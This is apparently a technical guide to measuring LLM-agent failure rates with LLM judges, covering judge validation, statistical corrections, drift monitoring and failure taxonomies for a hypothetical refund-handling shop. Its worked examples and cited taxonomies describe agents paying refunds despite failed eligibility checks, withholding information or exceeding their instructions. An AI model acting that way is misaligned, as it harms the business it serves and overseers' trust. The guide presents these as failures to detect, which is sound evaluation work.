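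People's standards can also shift while the rubric stays the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate research ideas in two rounds and tuned a judge to the first round's ratings. An unchanged idea written by people, included in both rounds, scored 0.44 points higher in the second. New AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in that round, but this may reflect the shift in standards rather than better ideas. A team can detect this kind of shift by mixing some old traces into each new batch that people rate.

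### Validating the shop's judge

The following procedure separates the traces used to improve the judge from those used to test it:

1. Sample the traces. With a failure rate of 5%, 400 random traces would contain only about 20 failures, so the shop adds traces from customers who complained and records how it chose each one. Choosing extra traces by the judge's own flags would inflate its sensitivity, because the failures it misses would rarely enter the sample. The shop then sets half the traces aside unread.
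2. Label the first half. At least two people grade each trace independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts received exactly the information that the judge received, so that differences in evidence couldn't cause disagreement. The shop should also have some traces graded from the full record, because labels based on the judge's view share its blind spots.
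3. Write the rubric. Graders discuss the traces on which they disagreed, and the person who interprets the policy settles them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) used a similar arrangement, sending conversations with high disagreement to a fourth, senior annotator instead of taking a majority vote. Each decision becomes a rule or an example in the rubric, and graders relabel any earlier traces that it affects.
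4. Compare the judge with the labels on this half and read every disagreement. Some will be the judge's mistakes and some the graders', while others will reveal a gap in the rubric.
5. Revise the prompt and repeat the comparison, still on this half.
6. Test once. People label the traces that were set aside, using the final rubric, and the judge grades them in a single run. The shop reports sensitivity, specificity and kappa, along with the kappa between the human graders.

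If the second half contains 50 failures and the judge catches 40, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The same labels can serve as the calibration set for correcting the failure rate on the shop's chart.

The shop should run the final test only once, because choosing the best of several prompts on the same traces tends to inflate the winner's score through luck. If ten prompts all had a true sensitivity of 80% and made independent errors, the best would score about 88% on those 50 failures. If the judge does badly and the team revises it, the next test needs newly labelled traces.

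A judge that agrees with people when first tested may also stop doing so later. *Who Drifted* (2026) replaced a judge's model with a different version, and its scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter prompt lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.23. Changes in traffic can have similar effects. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that has people grade about 300 outputs every week. The team compares both the judge and each grader with the majority label, and accepts the judge if its result falls within the range expected of people. In a week with harder cases, people disagree more and the range widens, so the judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find difficult.

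### How a rubric produced a 60% hallucination rate

Much can depend on a rubric's wording. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes an assistant for technical-support staff at a Romanian government agency. The assistant drafts solutions, and people carry them out. A judge compared its answers with the real resolutions of closed support tickets.

The first rubric had the judge compare each answer with what the human operator did. An operator might have corrected a database record, while the assistant could only propose the correction because it has no permission to change anything. The judge counted such differences against the assistant and reported hallucinations in 60% of its answers. A person found the problem after reading 20 of the verdicts, and the run started again with a new rubric.

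The new wording removed those false flags but caused milder distortions. Grades for agreement with the real resolution bunched in the middle of the scale, and a field meant for reporting gaps in the document collection was always "true". In an audit of 21 new verdicts, about 76% were sound. Extreme grades were the least reliable. A human reader overturned at least three of the judge's five verdicts of outright disagreement with the real resolution. People checked only 45 of the full run's 151 verdicts, mostly those with extreme grades, so the overall error rate is uncertain.

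The judge's grades also did not reflect an improvement in the assistant. After Mușetoiu changed the assistant to read whole tickets instead of fragments, its answers to 27 tickets contained 83% of the key database identifiers from the real resolutions, up from 46%. The judge's average grade went from 4.63 to 4.41 out of 5, not a significant change, but the grades had little room to rise. Mușetoiu uses averages to decide which applications need work and requires a person to confirm any single verdict before anyone acts on it.

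The shop could make the same mistake by asking the judge whether a reply "matches what a human agent would have done". If human staff can approve exceptions but the LLM agent has to escalate them, the judge would mark correct escalations as failures.

### How closely current judges match experts

Judges can agree very closely with people on concrete criteria. In *SecRespond* (2026), a security expert graded agents' responses to break-ins at 60 checkpoints. The weighted kappa between the expert and the judges, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.94. *iPrefBench* (2026) compared a judge with people on rubric criteria for 100 traces of phone-operating agents and found 95.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.89. Only one person graded each of these traces, so the results don't show whether two people would have agreed with each other more often than the judge agreed with a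 person.

Judges agree less with people when the criterion requires more interpretation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used judges to grade agents that explain the inner workings of neural networks. Kappa was 0.86 for task accuracy and 0.75 for description quality, but 0.48 for whether the agent's plan to validate its explanation was sound. Human graders also agreed less with each other on the plans.

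A judge's average agreement with people can hide poor agreement on one criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

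Agreement between people is a useful benchmark for these figures. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which covers complaint handling, the task most like the shop's, three people rated the fairness of 200 dialogues in three respects. Their ratings had average rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.83, so people can apply such criteria fairly consistently.

Four other studies allow a direct comparison between judges and people. *DeepSurvey* (2026) graded machine-written literature surveys, and *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) graded how people handled conflict and managed projects in conversation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined agents' plans for experiments, and *PAST-Bench* (2026) examined personal assistants.

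| Study | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSurvey* | Kappa 0.65 | Kappa 0.70 |
| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | Similar to people | Kappa 0.45 to 0.64 |
| *Beyond Accuracy*, experiment design | Correlation 0.41 and 0.54 | Correlation 0.73 |
| *PAST-Bench* | Within 0.25 points on 68.8% of samples | Within 0.25 points on 97.9% of samples |

In the first two studies, the judge agreed with the experts about as well as another expert would. In *PAST-Bench* it did clearly worse. The gap in *Beyond Accuracy* is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

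The table's correlations for *Beyond Accuracy* are for individual traces. When the researchers averaged the scores for each model under test, the judge's correlations with the two experts rose to 0.58 and 0.82. A judge can therefore be useful for comparing two versions of an agent but unreliable for identifying which customers received a bad reply. Two judges in the same study correlated at 0.98 with each other at the model level, so agreement between judges is a poor substitute for checking them against people.

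These figures also depend on how researchers count agreement. In *NC-Bench* (2026), kappa between a person and a judge on the same 60 responses was 0.75 for detailed labels and 0.90 for pass/fail, because some disagreements over labels did not change whether a response passed. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 but counts ambiguous cases, where rating indeterminacy matters most, as agreement with the judge.

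### Judges in other languages

Judges tend to be less reliable in languages with little training data, and researchers often don't check them there. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but not always in the languages where judges are likely to be least reliable. One team built a judge of dialogue coherence for five languages and checked it against human judgments only in English. Eight papers reported no direct check, and in three of those the judge graded text in low-resource languages.

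Where researchers did check, results were often poor. The review cites Watts and colleagues, who found that judges agreed less with people when scoring single responses, particularly in Bengali and Odia. It also cites Fu and Liu, who measured how consistent judges' verdicts were across 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of grades) of about 0.3. Larger models and multilingual training did not directly improve consistency. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. These studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better, but the shop can't assume so without a test.

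A judge's overall sensitivity can hide poor performance in one language. Suppose 10% of the shop's failures occur in Bengali conversations, and the judge catches 80% of failures in English but only 40% in Bengali. Its overall sensitivity is 76%, and a test set with 50 failures would include about five in Bengali, too few to reveal the difference. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the judge model and the prompting strategy separately in each language before deployment. The shop would therefore need a separate labelled sample for each language, graded by people who read that language well and know the refund policy.

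## Working out the real failure rate from judge scores

Suppose the shop has compared its judge with people and found a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. On a day when 5% of the 100,000 traces fail, the judge flags 3,500 of the 5,000 failures and 9,500 of the 95,000 sound traces. The chart therefore shows a failure rate of 13%, and the judge's precision, the share of flagged traces that really failed, is only 27%. At the same true failure rate, the precision of Mohammadi's reply-only judge would be only 9%.

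The general formula adds the failures that the judge catches to its false alarms:

flagged share = rate × sensitivity + (1 − rate) × (1 − specificity)

For the shop's judge, it gives:

| Real failure rate | Flagged share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 10.6% | 7% |
| 5% | 13% | 27% |
| 10% | 16% | 44% |
| 25% | 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 88% |

When real failures double from 5% to 10%, the chart moves only from 13% to 16%. Collecting the terms shows why:

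flagged share = (1 − specificity) + J × rate

The judge flags 10% of traces even when none fail, and each percentage point of real failures adds only 0.6 points to the charted rate. The chart therefore overstates failure rates below 25% and understates those above it. At 25%, missed failures and false alarms cancel out, but 30% of the flagged traces did not fail.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

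Solving the formula for the rate gives

rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, the corrected failure rate is (0.13 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.6 = 5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The denominator is Youden's J, so the correction doesn't work for a judge that does no better than chance.

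When failures are rare, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the chart shows 13% and the shop enters a specificity of 0.88 instead of 0.90, the estimate drops from 5% to 1.7%. At 0.92 it rises to 8.1%, and at 0.86 it is negative. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. With the specificity at 0.90, a sensitivity of 0.6 gives an estimate of 6%, and a sensitivity of 0.8 gives 4.3%.

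*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to language-model judges and provides code for it. In the paper, "positive" means a correct answer, whereas here it means a failure, so the shop has to swap its sensitivity and specificity before using the formula. If it enters the 87% of traces that its judge passed without swapping them, the formula gives an accuracy of 128%. The method cuts this to 100%, which would mean that the agent never fails. With the numbers swapped, the formula gives the correct accuracy of 95%.

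### How wide the interval is

The corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons. The judge scored only a sample of live traces, and people labelled only a limited number of traces to measure its sensitivity and specificity. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend includes both sources. Leaving out small-sample adjustments and using the shop's meaning of "positive", the variance is

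[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *r*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*a* + (1 − *r*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*b*] / J²

Here *p* is the flagged share among *n* live traces, *r* is the corrected rate, and *Se* and *Sp* are the sensitivity and specificity. People have labelled *a* failures and *b* sound traces. The first term covers the live sample, and the other two cover the calibration set. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side:

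| Live traces judged | Labelled failures | Labelled sound traces | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | ±10.0 points |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100 | ±9.3 points |
| 1,000 | 41 | 159 | ±8.2 points |
| 100,000 | 200 | 2,400 | ±2.0 points |

With 200 labels split evenly, the shop knows only that its failure rate is between 0% and 15%. Judging a hundred times as many traces barely narrows that range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity. Labelling more sound traces narrows it more. The third row follows a rule from Lee and colleagues, who first label about ten traces of each kind and then use the judge's error rates on those to decide how to split the remaining labels. The table also understates the work, because at a failure rate of 5% people would have to read about 820 random traces to find 41 failures.

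Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but their printed formula gives a number closer to 360. The example also favours a narrow interval, because the estimated accuracy is 0% and the part of the interval below zero is cut off.

In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, their interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval calculated from the raw scores almost never did, except at a few accuracy levels where the judge's errors cancelled out.

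### When people alone do better

The shop could also ignore the judge and count the failures in a random sample that people have labelled. With 200 labels and a failure rate of 5%, the margin of error is ±3.0 points, much narrower than for any of the 200-label designs in the table. About 460 labels would reduce it to ±2 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge estimates the failure rate more accurately than human labels alone, given the same number of human labels and unlimited judge calls. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below 85%, it is not more accurate at any failure rate. At a failure rate of 5%, both must be about 96% for the judge to be more accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

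The Rogan–Gladen correction does badly here because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's accuracy. If the labelled traces are a random sample of current traffic, the number of failures among them is also direct evidence of the failure rate, which the formula does not use.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses this evidence. It takes the flagged share of live traffic and subtracts the judge's average error on a random labelled sample. The refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and lets the judge adjust them:

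rate = failing share of the labelled sample + λ × (flagged share of live traffic − flagged share of the labelled sample)

Suppose people label 200 random traces and find that 6% fail. The judge flags 15% of those 200 but only 13% of live traffic, which suggests the sample happened to contain a higher share of bad traces than live traffic does. With λ = 0.25, the estimated failure rate is 6% + 0.25 × (13% − 15%) = 5.5%.

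Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, while setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI, which here would estimate 4%. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the variance smallest. For a large number of live traces, that is

λ = *r*(1 − *r*) × J / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

which is about 0.25 for the shop. A weak judge has a small J and therefore little influence.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the methods and derive their variances. Their formulas give these margins for the shop if people label 200 random traces and the judge scores all 100,000:

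| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.2 points |
| PPI | ±4.5 points |
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.8 points |

For this judge, PPI++ is barely better than counting failures in the human labels alone. A judge with 97% sensitivity and specificity would cut the variance by 59%, as much as having 2.4 times as many human labels would.

### What people miss by reading only the flags

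The formulas of Chen and colleagues assume that the choice of traces for human labeling doesn't depend on the judge's verdict or the traces' true quality. Many teams break this condition by having people review only flagged traces to save time.

At the shop, such reviewers would confirm 27% of the flags. They could conclude that at least 3.5% of all traces fail (0.13 × 0.27), but not how many failures the judge misses. The same flags and confirmations fit two quite different situations:

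| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures a day | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged failures | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Missed failures | 1,500 | 6,500 |
| Flagged sound traces | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 35% |

We cannot distinguish A from B by reading flagged traces, however many we read. Ordinary PPI assumes a random sample, so applying it to these labels gives an impossible result. Because 73% of the labelled flags are false alarms, it would estimate a failure rate of 13% − 73% = −60%.

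The shop can still label flagged traces more often, provided it also labels a random sample of the unflagged ones and weights each group's failure rate by its share of all traces. If 27% of the flagged traces and 1.7% of the unflagged ones fail, the overall failure rate is 0.13 × 27% + 0.87 × 1.7% = 5%. With 100 labels in each group, the margin is about ±2.5 points, slightly narrower than with PPI++ and 200 random labels. This margin is rough because a sample of 100 unflagged traces contains fewer than two failures on average and has an 18% chance of containing none.

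### Constrained maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood treats the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity as three unknowns, and finds the values that make the observed counts most probable. It is as precise as PPI++ when there are many labels, but can produce implausible error rates for the judge when there are few. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts these error rates to ranges calculated from the human labels. If the judge flagged 7 of 10 labelled failures, for instance, its estimated sensitivity must be between about 51% and 82%.

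These ranges are 75% intervals, so they will sometimes exclude the true value. The method adds some bias but reduces random error. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe model answers, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with alternatives such as PPI++, an effect similar to having roughly 10% more labels. Fitting separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence raised the reduction to as much as 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The theoretical analysis covers only fixed values for the judge's error rates, not ranges estimated from the same labels.

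Shen and colleagues also show that measuring the false-alarm rate accurately matters most when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 5%, a one-point error in the assumed false-alarm rate biases the estimated failure rate 19 times as much as a one-point error in the sensitivity.

### Reusing one calibration set

Labels are expensive, so a team would like to measure its judge once and use the result for months. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction allows this if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The failure rate itself may change. If the shop's failure rate doubles to 10%, the chart shows 16%, and the methods give different answers using the old labels:

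| Method | Estimate | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.6 = 10% | 10% |
| PPI | 16% − 8% = 8% | 10% |
| PPI++ | 5% + 0.25 × (16% − 13%) = 5.8% | 10% |

PPI++ does worst because it relies most on the old failure rate. It needs labels from the traffic that it is meant to describe.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, questions whether the judge's error rates stay the same when the system under evaluation changes. In the experiment, two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, took MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges then read each model's reasoning, without its final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct one. Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct the scores of both models.

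The differences below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. J is the same whether "positive" means a correct answer or a failure.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True difference | Raw scores | Shared calibration | PPI++, labels for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
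| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Gemma 3 was better than Qwen at biology, but the shared correction put it 22 to 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. With a shared calibration set, the corrected difference equals the raw difference divided by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so the correction enlarged the error already in the raw scores.

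Using separate labels for each model did not fully solve the problem. With them, the Rogan–Gladen estimate for biology with Mistral Large was −0.2 points, but its interval ran from −64 to +53. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, perhaps because with such a weak judge the estimate depends on how the labelled questions happened to differ from the rest.

The two papers are compatible, because Lee and colleagues state their assumption and name response length and style as things that could break it. The important question is whether a team can check the assumption. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a correction, but an interval that includes zero doesn't establish that sharing is safe. In maths, both intervals included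 zero, and the shared correction still gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a more direct check. For every new version, period or group of users, the team collects a small sample of trusted labels and tests whether the old calibration is still right on average. If it isn't, the team recalibrates or makes no claim about the level of quality. In the paper's test on 4,961 prompts, a calibration made for one chatbot configuration passed this check for three others and failed it, as it should, for a deliberately unhelpful one. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, not people.

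### Comparing two versions of the agent

The same reversal could happen when the shop updates its agent. Suppose the old version fails on 5% of traces, and the judge has the usual sensitivity of 0.7 and specificity of 0.9. The new version fails on 6%, but it writes more cautiously, and the judge flags fewer of both its good and bad replies, so the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.6 and its specificity rises to 0.93.

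| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure rate | 5% | 6% |
| Flagged share | 13% | 10.2% |
| Corrected with the old calibration set | 5% | 0.3% |
| Corrected with its own calibration set | 5% | 6% |

The chart shows an improvement, and correcting the scores with the old calibration set makes the agent look near-perfect. To avoid this, the shop should label random traces from both versions and use PPI++. If both versions handle the same test requests, comparing them request by request also removes much of the variation caused by differences in difficulty.

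With 200 labels from each version, the margin of error on the difference in failure rates is still about ±4 percentage points, so the shop could not confirm a rise from 5% to 6%. It should report that it can't tell which version is better, even if one has a lower estimate.

### Why the chart has moved

Time brings the same problem, because the judge, the agent and the customers can all change. Suppose the flagged share rises from 13% to 16%. At least three explanations fit:

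| What changed | Real failure rate | Failure rate for each kind of request | Judge's verdicts on old traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent got worse | 10% | Higher | Same |
| More customers ask for exchanges, which the agent handles badly | 10% | Same | Same |
| A judge update lowered its specificity from 0.90 to 0.87 | 5% | Same | Different |

The shop can separate the first two by calculating the failure rate for each kind of request. Suppose the agent fails on 3% of refund requests and 13% of exchange requests. If exchanges grow from 20% to 70% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 5% to 10% even though the agent is no worse at either task. Weighting this month's rates by last month's mix of requests gives 5% again. The judge may make different errors on exchanges than on refunds, so each kind of request needs its own labels.

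To detect a change in the judge, the shop can keep a fixed set of human-labelled traces, called anchors, and regularly rescore them with the current judge. The traces stay the same even if the agent changes, so a systematic change in their scores must come from the judge.

*Who Drifted* tests this method on streams of 1,200 scored items. The method re-scores one of 200 anchors after every five new items, and runs one alarm on the anchor scores and another on the live scores. Because a judge that becomes stricter can set off both alarms, the method attributes the change in scores to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off before the live alarm or within 300 items after it.

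For the new judge model described earlier, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. For the stricter prompt, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

The anchors need enough judge calls to keep up with the live alarm. The method detected the new model version in only 7% of runs when it had just 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 items. In a simulated shift towards harsher scores, with a shorter wait of 50 items, it attributed the shift to the system under evaluation in 48 of 60 runs.

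Anchors cannot reveal every change in the judge's accuracy. If customers begin to ask about a new warranty scheme, an unchanged judge may make more mistakes on those traces while scoring the anchors exactly as before. To detect this, the shop needs to label some recent traces.

### Checking every day without false alarms

A team that checks its chart every day has many chances to get a false alarm. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate when run once. *Who Drifted* ran such a test after every new anchor score and got false alarms in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed.

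A different kind of test stays valid however often people look at it. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the judge originally flagged 10% of the sound anchors. The shop starts with a stake of 1, re-scores a randomly chosen sound anchor and multiplies the stake by

1 + *b* × (*x* − 0.10)

where *x* is 1 if the judge flags the trace and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the size of the bet. With *b* = 2, a flag multiplies the stake by 2.8 and a pass multiplies it by 0.8. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The shop can check the stake after every bet and raise an alarm at 20, with a total false-alarm risk of no more than 5%.

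If the judge now flags 30% of the sound anchors, the stake reaches 20 after about 20 re-scorings on average. If the rate has risen only to 15%, this takes roughly 250 re-scorings, even with the best bet size. *Who Drifted* sets each bet from the earlier results and monitors several criteria for shifts in either direction. It raised false alarms in 2 of 60 unchanged streams, but after the switch to the new model version, it needed a median of about 500 live items to raise the alarm on chatbot answers.

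*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this trade-off between false alarms and delay central to monitoring. The team can apply such a test to scores, human corrections or the error rate in one group of users.

The same approach can track the real failure rate if people keep labelling some new traces. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from a model. In a question-answering test where the questions became harder partway through, adding the model labels shortened the time to an alarm. The false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout. More accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates.

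### Replacing the judge on purpose

Teams also change judges deliberately when a newer model comes out. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common expectation that newer judges are stricter. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than the old one. The new Gemma was stricter on a set of anchor proposals, but the difference on a wider set was small and uncertain.

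The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each one, so someone who read only its explanations would not have noticed the fault. Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

| Change in the scores | Remedy |
|---|---|
| They shift up or down, but the order of the items stays the same | Adjust the new scores |
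| Items change places | Score the old items again, or keep the old judge |
| They bunch around one value | Don't use the new judge |

Zhang and Yang report that about 200 judge calls on anchors are enough to tell these cases apart. They set their thresholds after seeing some of the data, then tested them on two further pairs of models. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchors showed that the new judge was stricter and needed adjustment, and a larger set of proposals confirmed this. However, the two versions fell on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold for 33% of the larger set, compared with 12.5% of the anchors, so a small audit can identify the kind of change but underestimate its size.

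For a pass/fail judge, the shop can measure the new model's sensitivity and specificity by running it on traces that people have already labelled, which, as Fiedler notes, takes no new human labels. If the new judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, the flagged share falls from 13% to 8.75% on the day of the switch, even though the true failure rate is still 5%. Correcting each period's flagged share for the sensitivity and specificity of the judge used in that period gives 5% both before and after the switch.

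## What a failure mode is and how traces are labelled

A failure rate, even a corrected one, does not show what to repair. Suppose four customers each receive a €60 refund that the shop did not owe, because the leaking kettle was 45 days old and the shop accepts returns for only 30. All four traces end with an accepted payment and the sentence "We have refunded €60 to your card." The causes differ:

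| Run | What happened | Failure mode | Possible root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent never called the eligibility check | Refund without eligibility check | The prompt presents the check as optional |
| 2 | The check returned "W2" (window closed), and the agent paid anyway | Misread eligibility result | The prompt never explains the tool's codes |
| 3 | The customer had bought two kettles, and the agent wrongly assumed that the newer one leaked | Guessed order | The prompt discourages follow-up questions |
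| 4 | The check returned "eligible" under an old 60-day rule | Outdated policy data | A database update failed |

The symptom is the harm that somebody notices, in this case the €60 that was not owed. The topic is "kettle refunds", and most traces on it contain no failure. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure mode as a recurring way in which a run departs from its intended outcome, and gives each mode a name, a description and the evidence that identifies it. The root cause is the condition that somebody has to change to stop the failure from recurring.

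Sorting these runs by symptom would put them in one category, even though they need different repairs. A firmer instruction to check eligibility would prevent only run 1. In run 4 the agent followed the procedure correctly, and its trace looks sound until someone compares the policy result with the current policy.

To label traces by failure mode, the shop needs an organised list of failure modes, called a failure taxonomy. It can write one after reading its own traces, use a published one, or have language models derive one.

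### Error analysis by hand

Langfuse's *Error analysis* describes a manual procedure that comes from qualitative research:

1. Gather a representative sample of traces.
2. Read each trace and write a free note about the first thing that went wrong, without using predefined categories.
3. Group similar notes into named categories. A model can draft the groups, and clustering can do the same for more traces than people could read.
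4. Label every trace in the sample and count each category.
5. For each category, decide whether to fix the prompt or code, add an evaluator, or just keep watching.

At the shop, the notes "paid right after the policy lookup", "never confirmed eligibility" and "ignored the W2" all describe a refund that was not owed. The first two belong in the same category, but the third belongs in a different one.

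*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research and practice, gives a stricter rule for the notes. The reader records the earliest failure that materially changed the run's chances of success and leaves out its consequences. In run 3, the agent picks the wrong order, then quotes the wrong delivery date, names the wrong model and pays the wrong refund. If the reader counted all four, long runs that went wrong early would dominate the chart.

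Jarmak also suggests testing each candidate step by asking whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if that step had been correct and everything before it had stayed the same. If the answer is clearly no, the step is a plausible cause. If the trace doesn't contain enough evidence to decide, the reader should leave the cause unresolved and note what was missing. If two readers keep dividing the same traces differently between two categories, the definitions may be unclear, or the traces may lack the evidence needed to decide.

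### Why about 100 traces

Teams are often told to start with about 100 traces. Jarmak attributes this advice to a 2025 guide by Gergely Orosz and Hamel Husain, and calls the number "an unmeasured protocol choice". There is also little evidence for the procedure as a whole. Jarmak cites that guide and one observational study, neither of which tested whether the procedure improves an agent.

Probability gives a rough idea of what 100 traces can do. If a failure mode occurs in a share *q* of the traces from which the sample comes, then

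probability of seeing it at least once in *n* traces = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

A random sample of 100 traces has a 99% chance of including at least one example of a mode that occurs in 5% of traces. The chance is 95% for a mode that occurs in 3%, 63% for one in 1% and 10% for one in 0.1%. The sample will reveal most of the common modes, but it can't show precisely how often they occur. If a mode turns up in 5 of the 100 traces, its true share could be from about 2% to 11%.

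Only about five of 100 random traces at the shop would contain a failure, so the shop should take most of its sample from flagged traces and complaints, and add some traces that no evaluator flagged. The counts then need weighting because flagged traces and complaints are oversampled.

Another option is to read traces until no new kinds of failure appear. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to build a taxonomy. Its annotators spent an average of 20 to 24 minutes on each trace, so 100 traces would take one person 33 to 40 hours. Jarmak advises starting with the 20 most recent failures, partly to check whether the traces record enough to explain a failure.

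### Two published lists

A published taxonomy saves much of this reading and allows comparisons between systems. The best known is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from 2025. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), its authors studied more than 200 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers develop categories while reading the material. The result was 14 failure modes in three groups:

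| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking the result incompletely or not at all; checking it incorrectly |

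*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a later MAST dataset contains 1,642 traces labelled by a language model. The frequency of each mode differs between revisions, so the shop shouldn't treat the frequencies as expected rates. *Maat* (2026), a paper on checking multi-agent workflows, omits them for the same reason.

MAST fits some systems better than others. Several of its modes require more than one agent, and the shop has only one. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined multi-agent systems in which each agent keeps a private context. Three MAST modes (lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) do not arise in these systems, and some failures that do arise have no MAST equivalent, such as when one agent has a capability that the others never discover.

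AgentRx, the taxonomy by Barke and colleagues, is closer to the shop's needs. Of its 170 failed runs, 39 come from a simulated retail support desk. Annotators first marked every failure in a run, then picked the critical one, which they define as the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. That failure received exactly one of nine labels:

| Category | Meaning | Share of retail failures |
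|---|---|---|
| Under-specified user intent | The agent lacked information that it needed | 33.3% |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent ignored its instructions or plan, or did more than they allowed | 20.5% |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent drew a wrong conclusion from a result | 20.5% |
| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent misunderstood the goal and made the wrong plan | 15.4% |
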